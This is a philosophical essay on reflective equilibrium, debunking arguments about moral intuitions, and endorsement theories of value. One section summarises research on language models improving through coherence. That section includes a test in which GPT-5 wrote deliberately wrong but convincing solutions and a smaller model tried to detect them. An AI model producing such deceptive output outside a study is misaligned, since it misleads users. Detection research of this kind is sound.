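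| Weights (account, systematicity, faithfulness) | Aid: drops Suit and Concert | Rescue and Liberty: drops Parity | Rescue and Liberty: keeps all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35, 0.55, 0.10 | **0.994** | 0.990 | 0.986 |
| 0.50, 0.20, 0.30 | 0.981 | **0.992** | 0.989 |
| 0.10, 0.10, 0.80 | 0.950 | 0.986 | **0.997** |

The bold score in each row is the highest any combination of theory and commitments can reach with those weights. When simplicity matters most, the man gives up the suit. With more weight on fit and on faithfulness to his starting point, he keeps the suit and gives up Parity. When faithfulness outweighs everything else, he keeps all five judgements even though they conflict, and Beisbart and colleagues would not count the result as an equilibrium.

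The differences are small and depend on how the man lists his judgements. If he added a holiday to the purchases he thinks permissible, accepting Aid would mean giving up three judgements instead of two, and Rescue and Liberty would come out best in the first row as well. The model also treats every commitment as equally firm, though hardly anyone is as sure of Concert as of Pond. Beisbart and colleagues say they left out degrees of firmness for simplicity and could easily add them.

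The man may also fail to find the best state. Using the weights in the first row, he first looks for the theory that scores best with his five current judgements. Aid contradicts two of them and Rescue with Liberty only one, so he chooses Rescue and Liberty, drops Parity to match, and stops. Changing only his theory or only his commitments would not improve his score now, although changing both together to adopt Aid would. He would have chosen Aid at the start only if systematicity weighed more than 4.8 times as much as account. So a person can revise conscientiously at every step and never reach the position that is best by his own standards.

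Beisbart and colleagues proved that the process always stops and that no step lowers the score. In a small network of seven sentences, they ran it from 500 random starting points, and it reached a best possible state in 95% of cases. When they instead varied the weights at random, it did so in 88%. The process rarely got stuck in their examples, but searching every possible theory soon becomes too much work for a real agent.

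They leave open how the weights should be set. The weights might be part of the method, vary with the topic, or be up to the agent. If they are up to the agent, then how much to care about simplicity is one more value it would have to test.

### Coherence as a way of improving language models

In arithmetic, unlike ethics, it is easy to check whether greater coherence brings someone closer to the truth. In *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026) studied why language models can become more accurate without anyone telling them which answers are right. They present their work partly as a formal account of reflective equilibrium.

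One measure of the coherence of a set of answers is the probability the model assigns to them together. Suppose that 30% of people put mayonnaise on both burgers and fries, while 17.5% put mustard on burgers and ketchup on fries. The first pair is more coherent, even though more people put ketchup on fries (35%) than mayonnaise. To find coherent answers, the procedure picks one question at a time and has the model answer it again, given its answers to the others. Debate between two copies of a model is a version of this procedure with only two questions.

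Qiu and colleagues' main theorem concerns a learner that has some correct answers and penalises sets of answers to which an existing model assigns low probability. They proved a lower bound on the learner's accuracy in bad cases, and showed that the bound is highest when the existing model is as close as possible to the process that generates the true answers. They recommend a model trained on a lot of text as the closest available. They say the theorem does not show that coherence prevents overfitting better than other methods, and they did not run that comparison.

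In Qiu and colleagues' main experiment, a small model with about a billion parameters answered sets of 100 school mathematics problems. Over 40 rounds, its average accuracy rose from 24.9% to 35.6% with the best setting, and from roughly 30% to 40% on problems outside the set. In early trials, some runs collapsed into a narrow range of coherent but poor answers. They reduced this by drawing half of the new answers from the model's original state. This plays much the same role as faithfulness in Beisbart and colleagues' model.

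They also had an even smaller model assess solutions to harder problems, including some solutions that GPT-5 had written to be wrong but convincing. When the small model judged solutions one at a time, it assigned higher probability to the deceptive ones than to the honest ones. When it compared solutions to related problems, the honest ones fit together better. False answers can therefore be easier to detect as a group than individually, though it is uncertain whether this would hold for deception that nobody requested.

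Qiu and colleagues consider the worry that a conspiracy theory can also be coherent. They reply that the search for coherence starts from a model that has already learned a great deal about the world. That is a good reply for arithmetic, but it means the improvement came from knowledge the model already had. They suggest that people likewise came to see slavery as wrong by noticing that it conflicted with universal human rights. Yet a slaveholder could have removed the conflict by denying that the rights were universal, and many did. Seeking coherence led people to favour abolition only if they were surer that the rights were universal than that slavery was acceptable.

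### Examining a mind with that same mind

Some circular justifications are plainly worthless, so a defender of Goodman has to explain why this one is not. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and artificial intelligence, attempts this in *Where Recursive Justification Hits Bottom*, an essay on the site Read the Sequences. He imagines creatures who believe that the more often something has happened, the less likely it is to happen again. When asked why they rely on a rule that always fails, they answer that it has never worked for them before, so their rule supports itself just as our opposite rule does.

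Yudkowsky responds by treating "Should I trust my brain?" as an ordinary question. He asks how well his brain works, on which kinds of problems, and how it came to be the way it is. He has to use that same brain to answer, since even trusting a computer program instead would be his own decision. He distinguishes this from declaring an assumption beyond question, because his inquiry continues and could lead him to trust his brain less.

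He contrasts it with a sheet of paper that bears two sentences, "Everything on this sheet is true" and "A helium atom has a mass of 20 grams." The sentences are consistent and the first supports the second, but nothing explains how the writing could have come to match the mass of real atoms. If such support were enough to establish a fact, anyone could learn physics without observing anything. There is at least a plausible explanation of how the brain's expectations could have come to match the world, because natural selection would have removed creatures whose expectations always failed.

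Reflection can also lead people to reject the views they started with. Yudkowsky observes that people who lose their faith begin by noticing, while they still believe, that prayers go unanswered or that the story of creation makes little sense. Someone who trusts the Bible because of its own claim to be true should see that any reason to doubt its other claims is also a reason to doubt that one.

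This defence of examining one's beliefs is convincing, but it is harder to extend to values. We can dismiss the sheet of paper because we have no explanation of how it could match the facts. If there are facts about what the man in the shop owes to distant children, we need to explain how his convictions came to match them. Natural selection may explain why he cares about a child in front of him, but it would have favoured caring that helped his ancestors to leave descendants, whether or not it was right. The philosopher Sharon Street argues that such influences have also distorted the tools we use to reflect. If there are no such facts, his convictions have nothing to match, and he needs some other way to tell honest reflection from a set of values that merely support one another.

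### Does a coherent outlook deserve to be believed?

The most common complaint about reflective equilibrium is that it treats people's opinions as credible without justification. Richard Brandt objected in 1979 that a person's confidence in a moral belief is no sign that the belief is credible, so an equilibrium might be no more than a coherent fiction. In *Is there a defensible conception of reflective equilibrium?*, Beisbart and Brun (2024) concede that coherence alone cannot create credibility. They say that some commitments must have a little credibility of their own, which coherence can then increase. They assume without proof that the increase can be large enough.

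Brandt could still ask why the commitments people hold should be the credible ones. Beisbart and Brun answer that a normal person's sense of what is credible is roughly reliable, and that anyone who is not a sceptic about justification has to assume this. The assumption is easy to grant for eyesight and memory, because we can check one against the other and both against what happens next. But people who disagree about what they owe to strangers have no agreed record of past successes to check their intuitions against. Beisbart and Brun leave the question of which judgements deserve trust to separate theories of intuition, memory and perception, so an agent would need such a theory before it could rely on its moral intuitions.

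Brandt also complained that the method amounts to "a re-shuffling of one's initial prejudices". In the formal model, whether this is true depends on the weight given to faithfulness. Beisbart and Brun think faithfulness to the starting point need only be strong enough to prevent a change of subject. For example, a theory on which promises have no force at all would hardly be a theory of promises. Michael DePaul goes further and allows a person's views to change completely, even when the new views do not follow from anything the person believed before. He also lets experiences count alongside arguments. Knight gives the example of a white middle-class man who makes up for a gap in his upbringing by watching a film about the lives of black working-class women.

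However, the method gives less guidance as it allows more. Singer called the wide version "close to vacuous", because it absorbs every criticism as one more background theory. T. M. Scanlon accepts much of this charge, but replies that the method still rules out privileging any class of judgements, or excluding any class of considered judgements, before reflection begins. This restriction is real, but it would not help the man in the shop choose between Aid and Liberty.

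He might find that both are defensible. In one example that Beisbart and colleagues tested, two theories tied for the best score and the computer chose between them at random. Rawls had already accepted that the order in which someone reflects may affect the views they reach. Scanlon suggests that two people who reach different equilibria should go back to where they diverged and ask who decided better. If neither did, he thinks, both views may be equally justified. That answer is less satisfying when someone is asking whether he may let a child die than when he is choosing between two careers.

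Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath give a more extreme example, in which someone sincerely judges that people are morally required to kill at random and applies the method without a mistake. The usual account of considered judgements does not exclude this conviction, and it could survive the whole process if it is firm enough. Knight compares such a person to a scientist so committed to creationism that following correct procedure still leads to unreasonable findings. Beisbart and Brun add that no account of justification can turn arbitrary starting points into sensible conclusions, and that a person can be justified in believing something false.

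These replies defend the method by lowering what we expect of it. The killer can use it to learn that he has reasoned well from his starting points. But an agent who asks whether its values are the right ones is asking, in part, whether its own starting points are like the killer's. If they were, applying the method carefully might not reveal it.

Stich makes a similar argument about reasoning, with a more ordinary example. Many people who play dice think that a seven becomes more likely each time one fails to appear. Stich and Richard Nisbett had argued earlier that some of these people would accept this as a general rule after reflection, so that their rule and their inferences would be in equilibrium. Some nineteenth-century logic textbooks endorsed versions of the fallacy.

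Beisbart and Brun reply that a wider equilibrium would include probability theory, which gives the gambler a reason to drop his rule, and they note that many people have corrected themselves. Stich argues that someone could still hold a foolish rule in wide equilibrium, particularly since many people are deeply attached to outlandish philosophical views. Counting only the equilibria of experts would not help, because a whole community of experts could go wrong. Beisbart and Brun think Stich asks too much when he wants such outcomes to be impossible. That is fair if equilibrium is only evidence that a rule is good, but Stich is attacking the stronger claim that being in equilibrium is what makes a rule justified.

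He then imagines two cultures that reason differently, each in ways that its own idea of justification approves. That approval gives nobody a reason to prefer one way of reasoning to the other. Stich thinks the choice need not be arbitrary, because people also want their beliefs to be true, to make them happy, or to help them predict and control nature, and they can judge a way of reasoning by how well it serves those aims. A person who doubts a rule of inference can therefore test it against their values, but they can test a doubted value only against their other values.

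## The view that intuitions should be weighed as outputs of mental processes

Beisbart and Brun leave open which judgements deserve trust. One answer is to treat an intuition like the reading on a fuel gauge. The reading is evidence about the tank because the needle normally moves with the fuel. A driver who learns that the needle is stuck should ignore it, however clearly it points to full. On this view, an agent should ask what mental process produced an intuition and when that process is reliable, and weigh the intuition accordingly.

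An intuition can fail this test even if it fits everything else the agent believes. A *debunking argument* is an argument that a judgement loses support because of its cause. The debunking arguments in this debate are meant to discredit only some moral intuitions, whereas Sharon Street's evolutionary argument threatens all value judgements if realism about value is true.

Yudkowsky describes the general idea in *The Lens That Sees Its Flaws*. A mouse can't correct for optical illusions because it doesn't know that it has a visual cortex, but people can because they know something about how they see. Yudkowsky once asked a man why he expected no nuclear war for a hundred years, and the man answered, "Pure hope." Yudkowsky imagines a billion worlds containing people who reason like this. He argues that these people would not be found mainly in the worlds that escape war, so their hope is not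 evidence about war. He grants that hopeful people might make peace slightly more likely, but says such a small effect could not justify a large change in belief.

Luke Muehlhauser, who wrote for the same community website, LessWrong, applied this to philosophy. Philosophers test theories against intuitions much as scientists test theories against observations, but philosophers have seldom asked where their intuitions come from. Muehlhauser names evolution, unconscious learning and mental shortcuts that replace a hard question with an easier one as sources. Such processes sometimes produce accurate judgements. Halberstadt and Levine found in 1999 that basketball experts predicted tournament results more accurately when they answered spontaneously than when they deliberated. The researchers could check those predictions against the scores, but nobody can check a judgement about the drowning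 child in this way.

### What the arithmetic shows

Bayes' rule makes the proposal precise. Let T be a moral claim and I the event that it seems true to the agent. Then

P(T | I) = P(I | T) × P(T) / [P(I | T) × P(T) + P(I | not T) × P(not T)]

Suppose the agent starts with a credence of 0.5 in T, and T would seem true to it with probability 0.8 if T is true and 0.2 if T is false. When T seems true, its credence rises to 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.1) = 0.8. If it then discovers that the process would have produced the intuition with probability 0.8 whether or not T is true, its credence returns to 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.4) = 0.5. The intuition may feel as compelling as before, but it is no longer evidence for T.

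Debunking an intuition removes a reason to believe T but gives no reason to disbelieve it, so the agent's credence goes back to its level before the intuition was counted, and no lower. If other arguments had already given the agent a credence of 0.9 in T, its credence should still be 0.9 afterwards.

Usually an agent only suspects that a process is unreliable. If the agent thinks there is an even chance that the process is uninformative in this way, the probability of having the intuition when T is false is 0.5, halfway between 0.2 and 0.8. Its credence in T should then be 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.25), about 0.62.

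The rule also implies that agreement is stronger evidence when people reach it independently. If three people independently have the same intuition, each with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, the odds in favour of T become 64 to 1. If all three inherited the intuition from one source, they provide no more evidence than one of them would. So an intuition that nearly everyone shares may have less support than it appears to.

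All of this assumes that the intuition has something to track, as realists about value think it does. A constructivist can say that it tracks what follows from the agent's own evaluative standpoint, and then ask whether hunger or vanity distorts the intuition. Someone who thinks there are no moral truths of either kind cannot use the formula as it stands, though they might still prefer judgements that help people to cooperate.

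Bruni, Mameli and Rini (2014), in *The science of morality and its normative implications*, argue that anyone who hopes to improve moral judgement through science must choose between standards of this kind. If "better" means morally better, the scientist needs a moral judgement to identify the improvement, and that judgement may come from the mental processes the scientist is examining. If "better" means more useful for shared goals such as avoiding conflict, the scientist needs evidence about how different ways of judging affect whole societies, which is hard to gather.

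It is also unclear where figures such as 0.8 and 0.2 would come from. The philosopher Robert Cummins argued in 1998 that we can calibrate an intuition only if we have some other way to find the right answers, in which case we don't need the intuition. This overlooks that we may be able to check a source in some cases and then rely on it in others, as people could check Galileo's telescope against distant buildings before trusting what it showed of the moon. But defenders of moral intuitions still have to find cases where they can check the answers independently.

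### Trolleys and brain scanners

Singer and the psychologist Joshua Greene have made the best-known case for selective debunking. Their argument concerns two situations based on work by Philippa Foot and Judith Jarvis Thomson. In one, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a side track, where it will kill one. Most people would divert it. In the other, the only way to save the five is to push a very large stranger off a footbridge into the trolley's path. Most people think this is wrong, although the numbers are the same.

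Many philosophers have looked for a principle that would justify both verdicts. One suggestion is that pushing the stranger uses him merely as a means. But *Ethics and Intuitions* (Singer, 2005) describes a variant in which the side track loops back towards the five, and the trolley will stop only because it hits a large man lying on the loop. Diverting the trolley also uses this man as a means, yet most people approve of it.

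Greene asked what causes the two verdicts instead of what justifies them. He proposed that the thought of pushing someone to his death triggers emotional alarm. The thought of throwing a switch does not, so in the switch case people fall back on counting lives. He held that emotion generally drives characteristically *deontological* judgements, which forbid some acts even when they would produce the better outcome, and that more deliberate reasoning drives characteristically *consequentialist* ones, which favour the better outcome. Psychologists call this a dual-process account.

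Singer adds an evolutionary explanation. For most of human history, people lived in small groups and could hurt one another only by hitting, pushing or strangling, so they developed quick emotional reactions to that sort of violence. He denies that evolution can show what is right, since "more evolved" does not mean "better", and argues that the age of a way of killing has no moral importance. Singer (2007) writes in *Should we trust our moral intuitions*, "Blowing up people with bombs is no better than clubbing them to death." He thinks we should disregard a reaction that depends on that difference, and that a method that gives it weight, such as reflective equilibrium, is at fault.

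### Evidence for the two processes

*The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience* (Berker, 2009) describes the experiments by Greene and colleagues, who scanned nine people in each of two studies and 32 more in a later one. Participants read about 20 dilemmas of each of three types: "personal" ones like the footbridge, "impersonal" ones like the switch, and ones with no moral content, such as which way to steer a turnip harvester. They had up to 46 seconds to read each dilemma and judge whether the proposed action was appropriate.

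A dilemma counted as personal if the action was likely to cause serious bodily harm to particular people, other than by deflecting an existing threat onto them. Personal dilemmas produced more activity in brain areas that researchers link to emotion, and impersonal ones produced more in two areas linked to reasoning and working memory. The dual-process account predicts this pattern, although one emotion-linked area, the posterior cingulate, was more active when people gave consequentialist answers to personal dilemmas.

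Greene also expected people to need extra time to overrule an emotional reaction. On average, participants took 6.8 seconds to call a personal action appropriate and 5.0 seconds to call one inappropriate. But one dilemma involved an architect who considers pushing an unpleasant boss off a building, and almost everyone quickly rejected that. Suppose ten people answer the footbridge question in 7 seconds each, five saying yes and five no, and all ten say no to the architect in 3 seconds. The average yes takes 7 seconds and the average no takes 4.3, even though yes and no answers to the footbridge question took equally long. When Greene and colleagues left out cases like the architect's, the difference disappeared.

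Later tests also gave mixed results. Berker reports that, as Greene predicted, people took longer to give consequentialist answers to difficult personal dilemmas when they had another demanding task to do, but they did not give fewer of them. Patients with damage to a brain area involved in emotion gave more consequentialist answers than other people, though some also had damage to an area that Greene associates with reasoning. Kahane and Shackel asked five moral philosophers to classify Greene's dilemmas, and only 15 of the 41 set a deontological option against a consequentialist one, according to a majority of the five.

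In 2019, Bago and De Neys asked people to respond to moral dilemmas first under time pressure while holding a pattern in memory, and again after they had time to think. Most of those who ended with the consequentialist answer had already given it the first time. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that people reach that answer by using reasoning to override an emotion. There is good evidence that different features of a dilemma engage different processes, but much less evidence that one of the two moral outlooks comes from emotion and the other from thought.

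Greene and colleagues did better at identifying the features. In 2009 they gave people different versions of the footbridge case. About 31% approved of pushing the man by hand, and 33% approved of pushing him with a pole. When the agent could drop him through a trapdoor, 59% approved if the switch was beside him on the bridge and 63% if it was farther away. Touching the man or standing near him therefore made little difference. When the agent intended the harm, people approved less if the agent used *personal force*, meaning that the agent's own muscles supplied the force that struck the victim.

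Berker objects that the versions differed in other ways, and that nobody tested cases such as forcing the man off at knifepoint. Participants who did not accept that killing one person was certain to save the five were also more likely to condemn it, so some were in effect judging a different case. Researchers still disagree about physical closeness. PsyPost's *Physical distance shapes moral choices in sacrificial dilemmas* describes an experiment in which Federica Alfeo and colleagues tried to separate its effect from that of the type of action, which they saw as an open question.

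### What makes a distant child seem different

An argument like Singer's about the footbridge applies to the man in the shop. If natural selection explains why he feels strongly for a child in front of him and weakly for one abroad, he has a reason to distrust his sense that it is permissible to buy the suit.

This assumes that distance is what moves him. The psychologists Jonas Nagel and Michael Waldmann pointed out that nearby victims usually differ from distant ones in other ways. We tend to learn of nearby victims' need more directly, are more likely to belong to the same group, and can often help them more effectively. In five experiments published in 2013, Nagel and Waldmann separated distance from these other factors and found that distance by itself made no difference to how obliged people felt to help.

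Nagel and Waldmann (2013), in *Spatial distance, availability of means, and moral obligation judgments*, found that people can feel more obliged to help when their means of helping are near the victim. Suppose a child is drowning in a pond in Leeds. A man in Lisbon who can launch a lifeboat beside the pond by pressing a button might feel more obliged to help than a man whose lifeboat is with him in Lisbon, although both men are equally far from the child.

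So if the man in the shop says that he may buy the suit because the child is far away, he is probably wrong about what moves him. He may instead doubt that his money will help. He can check that belief, and if aid works he should drop the excuse. Or he may be moved by seeing one child and not the other. *Archimedes in the lab* (Rini and Bruni) cites a finding by Small and Loewenstein that people are more likely to donate to identifiable victims of a disaster than to larger numbers of anonymous ones. On reflection, few people would say that a child's claim to rescue depends on whether the rescuer has seen a photograph.

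That supports his third claim, that nothing morally relevant separates the two cases, but it doesn't tell him which of the other two to give up. If visibility should make no difference, he could make his judgements consistent either by caring more about the distant child or by deciding that seeing the nearby one made him overestimate his duty. Singer's conclusion needs a further premise, such as that we appreciate what is at stake when we see a child and miss it when we don't. I think most people would find that premise persuasive, but it is a moral judgement about which reaction is accurate.

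### Whether the science does any work

Berker sets out Singer and Greene's main argument in roughly these steps:

1. The emotional process behind deontological intuitions responds to whether a harm is up close and personal.
2. Whether a harm is up close and personal is morally irrelevant.
3. So deontological intuitions respond to something irrelevant, and we should not trust them.

Step 2 is a moral judgement that no scan could establish, as Singer and Greene both accept. Berker objects that this step makes the scans redundant. The argument would be just as strong if we deleted the word "emotional" from step 1, or if both kinds of intuition came from a single part of the brain.

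He also doubts step 1. Frances Kamm imagines five people sitting on a giant turntable in the trolley's path. Someone can push the turntable to swing them to safety, but it will then crush a bystander. This is a personal harm by Greene's definition, yet Kamm judges it permissible. And once we find out which features people are responding to, those features may not seem irrelevant. A defender of deontology can also reply that consequentialist intuitions overlook things that matter, such as the fact that the person who dies gains nothing when the five survive.

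Shorter arguments that still rely on the neuroscience are no stronger. We can't show that emotional reactions are crude shortcuts that go wrong without knowing the right answers, which in ethics are in dispute. Nor does an evolutionary origin count against deontological intuitions in particular, since evolution presumably shaped our consequentialist ones too.

Rini and Bruni find the same pattern in other research. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein holds that people who object to letting companies pay to pollute are misapplying a rule of thumb against wrongdoing. He says his only assumption is that consequences matter, other things being equal. But the philosopher Michael Sandel, whom he criticizes, can accept that assumption and still think that paying to pollute removes a stigma that ought to remain. To show that Sandel reasons badly, Sunstein would have to assume that *only* consequences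 matter, which is the point in dispute.

Berker is right about the brain scans, but his objection is weaker against psychology in general. Step 1 is a claim about what people respond to, and people are often wrong about this. The moral premise isn't enough by itself if we don't know what to apply it to. Greene begins *The Secret Joke of Kant's Soul* with shoppers who praised the knit or sheerness of the tights they had chosen, when all the pairs were identical and they had favoured those on the right. Most people would probably have guessed that distance affects their sense of duty, but Nagel and Waldmann's experiments suggest that it doesn't.

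Berker allows that neuroscience can suggest where to look. He compares it to a friend who suggests a theorem to use in a proof. Once the proof is complete, its correctness doesn't depend on the friend's word. The comparison fits experiments on behaviour less well, because a mathematician can check every step of a proof, but the shoppers could not have discovered by reflection that position had swayed them. They would have to keep relying on the experiment.

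Greene has since offered an argument that does not require a list of irrelevant factors. According to Butterfill's *Moral Psychology*, he claims that judgements about unfamiliar moral situations are generally unreliable. Greene compares emotional reactions to the automatic settings on a camera, which work well in the conditions their makers planned for. Our emotional reactions come from evolution, culture and personal experience, so we should not expect them to handle problems that none of these has prepared us for, which may include whether to send money to a stranger on another continent.

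This is a better argument, but it doesn't favour consequentialism in particular. Reasoning slowly about an unfamiliar case helps only if the principles we reason from are sound. If we are unprepared to judge such a case by feeling, we may also be unprepared to judge that only the number of deaths matters in it.

### Where the doubts come from

Regina Rini argued in 2016 that selective debunking starts a regress. Suppose a critic says that the process behind an intuition does not track moral truth because it responds to something irrelevant. The claim of irrelevance is itself a moral judgement produced by some psychological process. The critic therefore has to ask whether this second process is reliable, which requires another moral judgement, produced by another process, and so on. Berker makes a similar point when he asks whether we should scan people's brains as they judge which factors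 are irrelevant, and then scan them again as they judge the results.

Debunkers might reply that every inquiry has to stop somewhere. Yudkowsky makes this point about trusting one's own brain, and defenders of reflective equilibrium rely on judgements they have not yet examined. Rini answers that debunkers aren't entitled to stop, because they rejected their opponents' intuitions on psychological grounds and so can't exempt their own from the same scrutiny.

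Whether that answer succeeds depends on what the debunker has demanded. A court can disregard a drunk witness without testing the judge for alcohol, because it has a specific reason to doubt only the witness. Similarly, a debunker who has specific evidence against one intuition need not examine the origin of every judgement used in the argument. But the court could not do this if the judge also seemed drunk. In the footbridge dispute, each side has given reasons to doubt the other's intuitions, so neither can act as the judge. When both sides already accept that a factor is irrelevant, as with the position of the tights, the regress is no more worrying than it is for any other belief.

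### Intuitions as learned skills

Singer and Greene describe moral emotions as old and inflexible. But Peter Railton, and before him James Woodward and John Allman, argue that moral intuitions come from sophisticated systems that learn from experience. In the simplest model of such learning, a person expects an act to turn out a certain way, sees what happens, and corrects the expectation by a fraction of the error. Suppose a child starts with no expectation about sharing, scored as 0, and sharing always turns out well, scored as 1. If each experience corrects a fifth of the error, the expectation rises to 0.2 after the first experience, 0.36 after the second, and about 0.89 after the tenth. By then sharing seems good to the child, who may not remember the experiences that made it seem so.

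If moral intuitions develop like this, a person who can't defend one may still have good grounds for it. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt told people about a brother and sister who sleep together once, in secret, using two forms of contraception, and come to no harm. Most said at once that it was wrong, and still said so after withdrawing every reason they had given. Singer takes this as a sign that the reasons were rationalisations. On the learning view, the reaction might summarise a lot of knowledge about how such relationships usually turn out.

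The intuition against pushing the stranger off the footbridge may come from ordinary life, where pushing people off bridges is disastrous and a plan that requires it usually contains a mistake. Someone whose intuitions come from that experience may be unable to accept that the stranger's body is sure to stop the trolley, which would explain the pattern Berker noticed in Greene's data. The intuition would then be a poor guide to what would be right if the story were true exactly as told, even though it is a good guide to real bridges.

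*Moral Learning, Rationality, and the Unreliability of Affect*, an article in the *Australasian Journal of Philosophy*, accepts that the learning systems are sophisticated but denies that this alone justifies relying on their outputs. Philosophers who appeal to an intuition still have to say why that intuition is trustworthy. Greene (2017), in *The rat-a-gorical imperative*, also stresses the limits of learning through emotion.

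These limits follow from the model itself, because a system that learns from feedback can only learn what the feedback teaches. A man who walks past a drowning child will see and hear the results, and other people will be appalled. If he buys a suit instead of sending money abroad, he only gets compliments. He will come to view buying suits more and more favourably, and he will never experience what happens to the child his money could have helped. Feedback can also teach the wrong lesson. Bruni and colleagues cite the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer's example of a rule to do what most people in one's group do, which leads to racist behaviour in a racist society. Someone who grew up there would have learned efficiently from feedback that such behaviour seems right.

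### When it helps to know the process

Knowing what process produced an intuition is most useful when an agent can recognise an error without taking sides on the moral question. Tversky and Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that threatened 600 lives. Offered either 200 people saved for certain or a one-in-three chance of saving everyone, 72% chose the certain option. When the same outcomes were described to other participants as deaths, 78% chose the gamble. Consequentialists and deontologists can agree that the choice should not depend on the wording alone, so anyone whose answer changes with the wording has a reason to reconsider.

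Even here, a closer look at the process can restore some trust in the intuition. Gigerenzer objects that "200 will be saved" leaves out what happens to the other 400, and that people may take the incomplete description as a recommendation. Rini and Bruni report that the effect disappears when the descriptions are complete. If Gigerenzer is right, participants were responding sensibly to what they thought the experimenter was telling them, and a person who discarded the intuition on first hearing about the bias would have done so too early.

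The evidence also has to concern how the process works in the case at hand. For example, the habit of accepting defaults makes people organ donors in countries where they have to opt out, and leaves them unregistered where they have to opt in, so it makes little sense to call the habit reliable or unreliable without specifying the setting. Berker gives a more extreme example, in which a brain area that is active when people make a certain logical mistake is also active when they judge that killing infants is wrong. He thinks nobody should give up that judgement unless they can find the same mistake in it.

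An agent also has to notice in time that an intuition may be unreliable. In *Unreliable emotions and ethical knowledge*, Hutton (2025) argues that people can form reliable moral beliefs from unreliable emotions if they learn to spot warning signs. Someone who feels contempt for a beggar may also feel uneasy about the contempt, realise he is in a bad mood, or see a friend wince. If he treats such signs as reasons to withhold judgement, many of his misplaced emotions will never become beliefs. This depends more on attention than on theory, and people can practise it without knowing anything about the brain.

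Hutton claims this only for people who are already moderately virtuous. A man whose friends share his contempt will not see them wince, and if he has never felt uneasy about it, he has no warning to attend to.

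## The view that values are settled by deciding, not by observing oneself

When a woman asks herself whether she cares about her career, her answer may partly determine whether she does. By contrast, an agent that weighs its intuitions by their causes is only observing what is already there. Several philosophers build on this difference and hold that a value is an agent's own because the agent endorses it. Some add that an agent who only observes its values has not yet asked whether to keep them.

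### Desires about desires

Harry Frankfurt gave the idea its best-known modern form in a 1971 article. Many animals have *first-order* desires, desires to do or not do something. People also have *second-order* desires, desires to have or lack other desires. In particular, a person can want a certain desire to be the one that moves them to act. Frankfurt (2005) connects this with our ability to observe our own minds as if from a distance, approve or disapprove of what we find, and want to stay as we are or to change.

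Frankfurt illustrated the difference with drug addicts. The unwilling addict craves the drug but wants not to act on the craving, so when he gives in, he acts on a desire he has disowned. Another addict, whom Frankfurt calls a *wanton*, has the same craving but doesn't care which of his desires he acts on. A willing addict is glad of his craving. As Scanlon explains, it is only a coincidence that the willing addict acts on a desire he wants to act on, yet Frankfurt holds him responsible for taking the drug. On this view, endorsing a desire can make it one's own even if the endorsement did nothing to produce the desire.

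Watson (1975), in *Free Agency*, had already asked Frankfurt Piper's question about what gives the smoker's second desire its authority. He argued that a person could be as indifferent to a second-order desire as the wanton is to his cravings. Frankfurt had said that people can commit themselves so decisively to a desire that no further question arises. Watson thought this was an arbitrary refusal to consider desires of a still higher order. Peeters, in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*, reports that Frankfurt later agreed that his notion of decisive commitment was "terribly obscure".

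Frankfurt then compared the commitment to checking a sum. Someone who has added up a column twice, and is confident that a third attempt would give the same total, can stop without being arbitrary. This explains how reflection can end, but it doesn't show that the person's conclusion is right, because someone with vile desires might be equally confident that further reflection would change nothing.

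Watson's own solution was to distinguish what people value from what they merely desire. He observed that when people deliberate, they usually ask which course of action is most worth taking, not which of their desires they should act on. Because that question is about the options rather than the person's desires, it does not start a regress to ever higher orders of desire.

### Korsgaard on the need for reasons

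Christine Korsgaard also begins with the ability to step back from a desire. According to Carlsmith's *Choice and Practical Identity in Korsgaard's Ethics*, she thinks instinct determines how other animals respond to what attracts or repels them, whereas self-consciousness gives people a "reflective distance" from their impulses. People have to choose which impulses to treat as reasons, and they rely on *practical identities* to do so, or "descriptions under which you value yourself and find your life worth living". For example, a nurse may stay late with a frightened patient because that is what a nurse does. She may not have chosen the circumstances that led her to nursing, but Korsgaard says it is up to her whether being a nurse gives her reasons.

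She can then ask why it should. Perhaps she values being a nurse because she values being useful to her town, but the same question arises about that. Korsgaard's way of stopping the regress, in *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), goes roughly as follows:

1. To act at all, a person must treat something as a reason, and for that they need some practical identity.
2. They have this need because they are human, meaning a creature that reflects and can't act without reasons. It does not come from being a nurse or a citizen in particular.
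3. So anyone who takes a practical identity to give them reasons is also treating their own humanity as important.
4. They must therefore value their humanity, or else accept that they have no reason to do anything.

A person who asks for a reason to value their humanity is already using the capacity they are asking about, so Korsgaard thinks the regress of reasons stops there and not at an arbitrary point.

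The third step is open to doubt. People also need oxygen to value anything, but that doesn't make oxygen the source of their reasons. Even if a man must value his own humanity, it takes a further argument to show that he must value anyone else's. Korsgaard offers one, based on the claim that reasons are by nature shareable between people. If it succeeds, the man in the shop can't dismiss the distant child as no concern of his, though he still has to work out how much to give.

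Carlsmith also argues that the account gives no guidance in a large part of life, because many different identities are morally permissible. He imagines a young man from an atheist family who opens a Bible out of curiosity, is struck by a passage in Matthew, and wonders whether to become a Christian. The young man can learn from his existing identities only that he is an atheist who values science. But he is asking whether to keep his current values, and Carlsmith objects that "The accused cannot also be the judge," meaning that those values cannot settle that question.

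More information might help the young man, since he could be wrong about whether God exists. But Carlsmith also describes a businessman who knows more about poverty than the social worker he is talking to, and still wonders whether he should care about it as she does. Knowing the facts doesn't settle how he should value them. Korsgaard accepts that our particular values are ultimately ones we happen to hold, which may be true but would not help the businessman decide.

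### Two ways to ask what one wants

Richard Moran's book *Authority and Estrangement* (2001) centres on the difference between discovering an attitude and deciding on one. In his summary of the book, *Precis of Authority and Estrangement* (2004), he contrasts the question "What was I about to do?" with "What am I going to do now?" A person answers the first by discovering an intention they already had, and the second by forming one. The same words can express either kind of question. A woman who asks herself "Do I want children?" may be wondering what her envy of her sister shows, or she may be trying to make up her mind. In the first case she takes an *observer's stance* towards herself (Moran calls it theoretical), and in the second a *deliberative stance*.

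Someone who wonders whether they believe that the neighbours own a dog normally thinks about the neighbours, not about themselves. Moran says the question about the belief is *transparent* to the question about the dog, because the person answers both by considering the same reasons. He extends this to desire, saying that people can answer the question of what they want by asking what is "worthwhile or diverting or satisfying" (quoted from his book in Moya, 2006, *Moran on Self-Knowledge, Agency and Responsibility*).

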